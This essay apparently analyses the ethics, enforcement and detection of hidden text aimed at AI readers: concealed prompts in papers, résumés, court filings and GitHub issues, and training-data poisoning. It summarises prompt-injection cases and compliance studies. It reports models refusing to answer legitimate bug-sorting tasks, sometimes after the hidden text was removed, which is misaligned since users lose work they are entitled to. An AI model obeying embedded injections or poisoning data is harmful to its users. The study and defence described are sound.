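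Hidden praise in a paper isn't justified by the argument that the AI had no permission to read it. ICML condemned such prompts in 2025 even though only reviewers who broke its rules could have triggered them. The authors were still trying to influence a decision that belonged to the conference.

### Hacking back

The closest modern argument about self-help concerns companies that want to attack their attackers. Companies may monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic. According to Lawfare, *hacking back* typically means acting on someone else's network. In the United States, hacking back could put a company's employees in federal prison, according to another Lawfare article.

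The usual objections are practical. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) lists the risks of hitting the wrong target, harming bystanders and escalating the conflict. Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Lets Loose the Cyber Pirates* adds that attackers work hard to hide and often belong to loose, temporary groups, so it is hard to know whom to blame.

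A poisoned web page has features of both defence and hacking back. The owner changes only files on their own server, but intends to affect someone else's model. Escalation is a smaller worry, though developers respond with better filters. The first two objections apply in full, since the poison can reach careful developers and everyone who uses their models.

US policy on hacking back loosened in 2026. In March, an American official said the government was "not interested in fighting pirates with pirates", The Record reported. In July, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, announced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences governments once gave private ships to attack their enemies. In August, the presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) created a narrower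 programme in which vetted companies may hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf.

Even under this programme, companies can decide little for themselves. Officials must approve each operation in writing. A company that finds it has hit an American system by mistake must stop and report it. The government can also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that the memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking laws.

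The safeguards show that a supporter of private retaliation still thinks it needs an identified target, someone else's approval and a way to stop, though it would be absurd to demand a million-dollar bond from an illustrator. Poison Fountain has none of these three things. Its organisers can't choose which developers collect the material, and they can't remove it from a trained model.

### Truth and harm to other people

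Checking whether content is true distinguishes a genuine medical study from one that a manufacturer invented, and Cloudflare's factual decoy pages from Poison Fountain's faulty code. This test is less useful for hidden prompts, which are mostly instructions and so neither true nor false. It also misses a résumé whose hidden keywords are all true, or an otherwise accurate hotel page that leaves out the nightclub next door.

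Not every falsehood is wrong, either. TrackMeNot, the browser extension that led Brunton and Nissenbaum to write their book, hides a person's real searches among invented ones. After a lecture about it, a woman in the audience said she was deeply troubled to hear dishonesty praised. Immanuel Kant would have agreed, since he thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for a victim. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that most people would excuse a lie told under duress or to prevent serious harm. I find this more convincing for invented searches, which mainly confuse the company that records them, than for a false page that strangers may believe.

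Their argument about "data pollution" works the same way. They compare it to polluting a river, which people condemn because they already agree that the river should be clean, whereas nobody has agreed that a company's marketing profiles should be accurate. On their view, polluting data is wrong only if there is an ethical reason to keep it accurate that outweighs what the polluter is protecting. Polluting a public health database would usually be wrong by this test. They also think spoiling your own data is easier to defend than spoiling other people's or disrupting a whole system.

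On this scale Glaze is the easiest to defend, Nightshade is harder because it affects strangers, and Poison Fountain's faulty code is the hardest. An AI company that took pictures without asking has a weak claim to clean data, but the people who use its model have a separate claim.

However, harm to others can't be the whole test. Elliott's instruction harmed nobody, since no software read it. And some conduct that makes models worse is plainly acceptable. For example, an artist who takes every picture offline deprives a model's users of something, but few people think the artist owes them the pictures.

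### Withholding data instead of spoiling it

*Data Leverage* (2020) calls this kind of refusal a *data strike* and traces it to boycotts and other protests in which people stop using a technology. Users can leave a service, keep using it with privacy tools, or block advertisements so that companies learn less about whether the advertisements work. Strikes probably don't need much central organisation, because online protests have spread without it. A website that blocks AI crawlers does something similar.

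A strike is easier to justify than poisoning because it puts nothing false into anyone's model. Its weakness is that models already trained on an artist's work keep what they learned after the artist takes the work offline. *Data Leverage* says a strike's success depends on how well regulations can force companies to retrain or delete their models after people remove their data.

Poisoning shares that weakness, because it doesn't remove the old pictures either and, like a strike, mainly affects future training. The better argument for poisoning is that a strike can fail even for new work, since scrapers may ignore a request to stay away or find copies on other sites.

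Brunton and Nissenbaum expect people to look for a less harmful method before they use a more harmful one. They were pessimistic about the alternatives in 2015, when opting out often meant giving up phones and credit cards, and companies had shown little interest in restraining themselves. A website owner in 2026 has more choices, and if blocking works, poisoning is hard to justify as self-defence. An artist who has to post on somebody else's platform still has few alternatives, and so has a better case for poisoning.

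Proportion matters even when no gentler method works. Brunton and Nissenbaum defend sending enough invented searches to spoil a search engine's profile of a user, but not enough to shut the engine down. Disabling a system would require convincing proof that its owner was doing something oppressive or clearly unfair. But people who poison data rarely know the extent of the wrong they are responding to or the harm they will do. An artist may not know which companies used a picture, and can't count the people a poisoned copy will affect. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer methods that do little harm if misjudged.

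### The criteria applied to eight cases

The last column gives a verdict, with the state of opinion in brackets. The verdicts are mine, even where most of the people concerned agree with them.

| Case | Hidden? | Gain over rivals? | Authority over the task? | Notice or consent? | AI reader invited? | Truthful? | Who else may pay? | Proportionate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
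| Author's hidden request for praise | Yes | Yes | No | No | Varies | An order | Other authors | No | Wrong (organisers agree) |
| Conference's marker phrases | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | An order | Co-authors | Mostly | Acceptable (some reviewers object) |
| Litigant's hidden instruction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Varies | An order | The opponent | No | Wrong (courts agree) |
| Company's list that hides its own interest | Interest only | Yes | No | No | Yes | Varies | Readers, rivals | No | Wrong (marketers differ) |
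| Artwork altered with Glaze | Mostly | No | Own picture only | Varies | No | No | Few people | Yes | Acceptable (wide sympathy) |
| Harmless maze of true facts | From visitors | No | Own site only | Varies | No | Yes | Few people | Yes | Acceptable (few object) |
| Page of false facts for crawlers | Varies | No | Own site only | Varies | No | No | Model users | No | Wrong (disputed) |
| Maintainer's false promise to bots | No | No | Yes | No | Varies | No | Honest newcomers | Mostly | Acceptable as a last resort (disputed) |

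Only the column on proportion matches the verdict in every case, which is unsurprising because judging proportion already involves weighing most of the other considerations. The column on rivals is the next closest and fails only for the page of false facts, whose author gains no advantage over anyone but may mislead people who had no part in the dispute. Concealment is a much worse guide, since the content is mostly or fully hidden in five of the eight cases, and three of those five are acceptable.

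People agree most firmly about the first and third cases, although some of those involved defended themselves. Most people who have commented on the marker phrases approve of them, but reviewers such as Auer object to the secrecy. Critics of Glaze mostly question whether it works, not whether artists may use it.

The other cases are less settled. Many marketers regard lists that favour their own company as ordinary promotion, and I've called the undisclosed kind wrong mainly because an AI tool may remove the clues that would make a reader sceptical. Poison Fountain's supporters would reject the verdict on false facts, since they believe machine intelligence threatens humanity. If they were right about the danger and poisoning would reduce it, poisoning might be proportionate, but they would need good evidence for both claims.

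I've been lenient towards the maintainer's trap because a bot that falls for it loses only its place in the queue. Godot's maintainers made an honest request first, which is the better order. I would be less lenient if a trap made the bots' owners pay for extra work or destroyed anything.

Much of the disagreement is easier to understand if you consider the position of whoever wrote the content. Authors, litigants and companies seeking customers want a favourable decision or recommendation, and the people who rely on it are entitled to an honest basis for it. Conferences and maintainers may run checks to protect their own decisions, but they owe some care to people who have done nothing wrong. Artists and website owners who never offered their work for training may resist, as long as the burden doesn't fall mainly on strangers.

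Many people are in more than one of these positions. A news publisher may want AI search tools to recommend its articles while trying to keep them out of training data. It can reasonably admit one crawler and block the other. But if it serves false text to the unwanted crawler, it needs to identify that crawler correctly, because a mistake would put the false text in front of its own readers.

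## Which rules are enforced, and do they work?

Conferences and courts can enforce rules on hidden prompts more easily than most other bodies because they receive the document and decide what happens to the person who submitted it. Website owners have less power over crawlers that ignore robots.txt. They may see a crawler's visits in the server's records but often can't tell who sent it, and the only thing they can withhold from its operator is the pages.

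| Rule or setting | Who can find a breach | Who can punish it | Heaviest known penalty | Evidence that conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference rules for authors | Organisers, reviewers, later readers | Organisers | Desk rejection | None |
| ICML's ban on reviewers using models | Organisers, in careless cases | Organisers | Rejection of the reviewer's own paper | None yet |
| Duties of good faith in court | Judges, opponents, court software | Judges; the bar, for lawyers | A fine of about $16,000; provisional suspension | None |
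| Search companies' spam rules | The company | The same company | Removal from results (no known case for prompt injection) | None |
| robots.txt | Site owners, in part | Nobody | None | Large companies obeyed in one test |
| Employers' screening of résumés | Employers and their suppliers | Employers | Rejection | Hidden text became rarer in 2025, cause unknown |
| Hidden attacks on GitHub | Anyone who reads the raw text | Maintainers and GitHub | Deletion of the text | None |

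The penalties don't match the danger very well. A Brazilian court heavily fined two lawyers for a sentence that misled nobody, while people who hid instructions on GitHub to steal passwords mostly faced no visible consequence. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo checked the 43 attacks they had studied and found that eight had disappeared. The account that posted seven of them had removed those itself, and only one targeted project had deleted the text. Others had closed the reports, where agents can still read the hidden instructions.

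Site owners who want more than a voluntary standard can have an intermediary block crawlers. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites with two programs that were identical except that one identified itself as ChatGPT's page fetcher and the other as a browser. About 21% of the sites refused the first but served the second. A few intermediaries were responsible for most refusals, and 88% of the refusals of such fetchers didn't appear in the site's robots.txt.

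That 21% probably overstates how often sites block a genuine assistant. Anthropic's own fetcher, which connects from an address the company publishes, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it, so some sites may be blocking impostors. But most of the refused pages also loaded when the imitation identified itself as a browser, so this kind of enforcement gives an advantage to crawlers that misidentify themselves.

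### Did anyone change their behaviour?

Very little before-and-after evidence exists, partly because most of the penalties are recent. ICML announced its penalties for reviewers in March 2026, after they had written their reviews, so its figures describe how reviewers behaved before anyone had been punished. Repeating the count in 2027 would help, although reviewers who had learned to remove the marker phrases would look the same as those who had stopped using models.

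The nearest thing to a follow-up on authors is a scan of ICML's 2025 papers in *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025). Murray found no hidden prompts in the 3,257 accepted papers still listed, although the organisers had reported a handful in accepted papers. Authors may have deleted the prompts from their final versions, or the scan may have missed them. Murray also found a hidden prompt in a paper that seemed to be under review for a computational linguistics conference, and alerted the editors.

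Reports from the courts are just as hard to interpret. Brazilian judges punished several more lawyers in the months after the first fine, which could mean the fine didn't deter people or that courts had started looking. Some of the documents may also have been older than the fine. In Connecticut, Elliott hid more text after the judge ordered him to explain himself, so the threat of a sanction didn't stop him.

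No new rule explains why hidden text in résumés became rarer in late 2025, and the cause remains untested.

Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on web pages in October 2025, then looked up archived copies of those pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection at that time. Many injections are therefore old, but we can't tell from this figure how many owners had removed theirs, because the team started with pages that still had them. When the team reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the prompts in the body of the page were gone, some because a job or product listing had expired.

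Khodayari's team also cites a Google count in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That would be a useful baseline for judging Google's May change to its spam policy, but no comparable later count seems to be public.

The clearest evidence of a rule affecting conduct comes from robots.txt, which carries no penalty. In the Duke University test, three large companies' crawlers stayed away once the file disallowed them, while anonymous programs mostly didn't. Within days of user complaints, the developer of jqwik replaced his instruction to delete code, though nobody had fined him. Being identifiable may matter as much as the size of the penalty, but two cases are weak evidence.

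### How software finds hidden text

A program can look for hidden text by comparing a file's stored text with the text a person would see. It extracts the stored text, makes an image of the page, and reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR). Words in the file but not in the image are probably hidden.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first looks for passages that resemble a known hidden prompt, such as "give a positive review". It then makes an image of only that part of the page, compares it with the text, and raises an alarm if the suspicious words are missing from the image. Both steps are necessary, since a paper about prompt injection may quote dozens of malicious instructions in plain view.

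PhantomLint flagged three of the 3,257 ICML papers. All three were false alarms caused by OCR errors, two on non-English letters and one on very small type. At that rate (0.092%), a conference with 10,000 submissions would get about nine false alarms. The scan took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, so scanning the whole set on one laptop would take about two and a half days.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents, including 113 real ones with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and research papers. The tool caught all 113. But Murray had found most of those by searching Google for phrases very similar to the ones on the tool's list, so both the search and the tool might have missed prompts that were worded differently.

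In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a harder test from 29,322 artificial PDFs. Their best detector, which combined the text with information about how the file draws it, missed two of 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4%). If that rate held at a conference with 10,000 harmless papers, about 400 would come under suspicion.

The paper's accuracy figures imply that all 78 false alarms were among the 973 harmless files created as close matches for the injected ones, a rate of 8% for those files and zero for the rest. The detector also did worse than guessing on messages spelled out through an acrostic. A standard filter given only the extracted text caught 25% of the injected files, because extraction had discarded the evidence that the text was hidden.

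A PDF can display one word while software extracts another, even without a hidden passage, because the file stores the shapes of its letters separately from the characters they stand for. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways the visible page and the extracted text can differ. Each of the seven commercial AI services tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them.

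The model mattered less than the software that read the file. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were vulnerable to the same 15. Google's Gemini website was vulnerable to none for documents of 80 pages or fewer, apparently because it read the pages as images. At 120 pages it was vulnerable to 21, and the site didn't notify the user that the method had changed. A lawyer who tests a service on a short brief can't assume it will handle a long exhibit the same way.

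### Harmless text that looks suspicious

Some documents contain invisible text for good reasons. A PDF can include replacement text so that screen readers and search functions work, and many web pages have an invisible link, read aloud by screen readers, that lets blind visitors skip the menu. A tool that treats all invisible text as an attack would penalise people for making their documents accessible.

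PhantomLint should avoid most of these mistakes because a description of a chart doesn't resemble a request for a good review. Searchable scans should also pass, since their invisible text repeats what is on the page. But Murray's real documents included only two harmless web pages, far too few to measure how often accessibility text causes a false alarm.

Liu and Ming's own scanner checks PDFs for suspicious file structures, not suspicious wording. Among 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, it flagged 0.46% for text that could replace what the reader sees and 0.48% for hidden text. Both rates were lower among 4,722 academic papers, but it flagged 6.81% of those papers for fonts that don't reliably identify their characters. The researchers checked 30 of these by hand and found them all harmless, mostly the product of LaTeX, typesetting software many scientists use. They recommend using the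 scanner only to choose files for a closer look.

None of these studies reports a separate false-alarm rate for accessibility text, so an organisation that screens documents automatically doesn't know how many disabled people, or people writing for them, it will wrongly flag. Deleting the text isn't a good solution either. *Not an A11y (2026)* explains that AI agents on Android phones rely on accessibility information because it takes fewer resources and is more reliable than reading screenshots. The same information can carry hostile instructions, so agents have to use it without following those instructions.

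### Teaching models to ignore embedded instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their models should not automatically obey instructions in the material they read. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), instructions in attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, although a user can choose to give them some. In its constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic says that when a user shares an email, for example, Claude should take into account that the email contains instructions but shouldn't treat them as orders.

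In the newest published test of how well models resist such attacks, Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, obeyed 19% of them. A larger GPT-5.6 model and three Claude 5.5 models obeyed none. Each model faced each attack only once, so a model that obeyed none could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases and Claude Sonnet in 16, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. Sonnet still gave no answer to four of the items after the researchers had removed the hidden text. A project that wants its bug reports sorted might reasonably prefer a model that ignores the hidden instruction and sorts them.

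Models can also recognise an instruction and follow it anyway. Khodayari's team saw this six times. In one case, a model warned about a page but still followed its instruction to switch to German.

Developers who build software around a model can help by keeping the user's instructions separate from the document. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this on artificial résumés and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening result. Filtering out suspicious text still left 16.7% of the attacks effective, while separating the instructions from the résumé left none. These results cover only one benchmark's attacks, and Ye's experiments with role labels showed that a model can mistake a document's text for a user's request even when the software has labelled it correctly.

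### Why the compliance rates differ so much

Differences in the hidden instructions seem to explain why ICML's success rate was over 80% while the rates in the GitHub and web studies were low.

| Test | Typical hidden request | What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML's detection prompts | Include two phrases in the review | A PDF | Over 80% for most models |
| Attacks from GitHub | Reveal secrets, forge a decision or do unrelated work | Raw text, including hidden comments | 19% for one small model, none for four others |
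| Injections from the web | Abandon the summary and write something else | Plain text, page code or a structured copy of the page | At most 8%, for small models given plain text |

A model could do what both ICML and the reviewer asked by writing the review and including the two phrases, much as it would follow a note about formatting. By contrast, most of the web prompts were instructions to drop the task and do something absurd, such as print random numbers, and many of the GitHub attacks were requests for things that developers train models to refuse. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to forge a decision but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, which fits this explanation, although the numbers are too small to prove much.

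The document's format probably matters too. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that their success rate depended on how each model read the PDF, and Liu and Ming's results make that plausible. In the web study, models followed 3.9% of injections when given plain text but 1.1% when given the page's code, which often shows that a passage is hidden. About 20% of the attempts with page code failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model, so part of the drop isn't due to resistance to the injections.

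Format can't be the whole explanation. Li's group also hid instructions in research papers, but these asked for a positive review, and GPT-5.4 raised its score in only 9.5% of cases. The comparison with ICML's test is rough because the two tests measured different things and ICML didn't name its models. It still suggests that models are more likely to add a harmless phrase than to change their verdict.

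The wording and the models also differed. ICML's organisers could test their instruction on current models before using it, whereas many website owners seem to have copied a template. The 13 models Khodayari tested included small ones that rarely noticed an injection. No study has varied the request, the format and the model separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

### What better models would and wouldn't stop

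A model that followed its developer's policy perfectly would ignore an author's hidden request for praise and, for the same reason, ICML's hidden request for marker phrases. Training models to resist hidden instructions therefore protects peer review from dishonest authors but also makes it easier for reviewers to use a model undetected. Developers could in theory train models to obey only harmless hidden requests, but attackers would then try to make harmful requests look harmless.

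Detection software has the same drawback. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose that editors first compare each paper's stored text with its visible text to find prompts hidden by authors, then add hidden text of their own to catch reviewers who use AI. A reviewer could run the same comparison and remove the editor's text. Editors would still catch careless reviewers, as ICML did, but perhaps fewer once AI tools remove hidden text automatically.

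Software projects face a similar choice. Removing all hidden comments stops the attacks but also removes the notes that projects write for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so an agent receives hidden text from a project's own members but not from strangers. They also advise that an agent reading strangers' reports should have no passwords and only the permissions it needs.

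Conferences can't filter by author in this way because reviewers choose their own tools. That strengthens the case for a logged model like the one NeurIPS planned to test.

Better training and better filters would do little about text that contains no instruction for a model to resist, such as the hidden keywords that Zhang and colleagues found in most of the résumés they flagged. Software that compares a document's stored text with its visible text can find those keywords if it checks the whole document, but an applicant can make the same exaggerated claims in visible text.

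Liu and Ming also tested false statements in place of commands. When a service extracted the false version of a document, its model usually repeated the claim as part of the contents. The model was summarising the document it had received, as the user had asked.

Germain's hot-dog page contained no instructions either, so a model trained to ignore embedded instructions could still have repeated his ranking as fact. To avoid that, it would have had to treat the page as unreliable.
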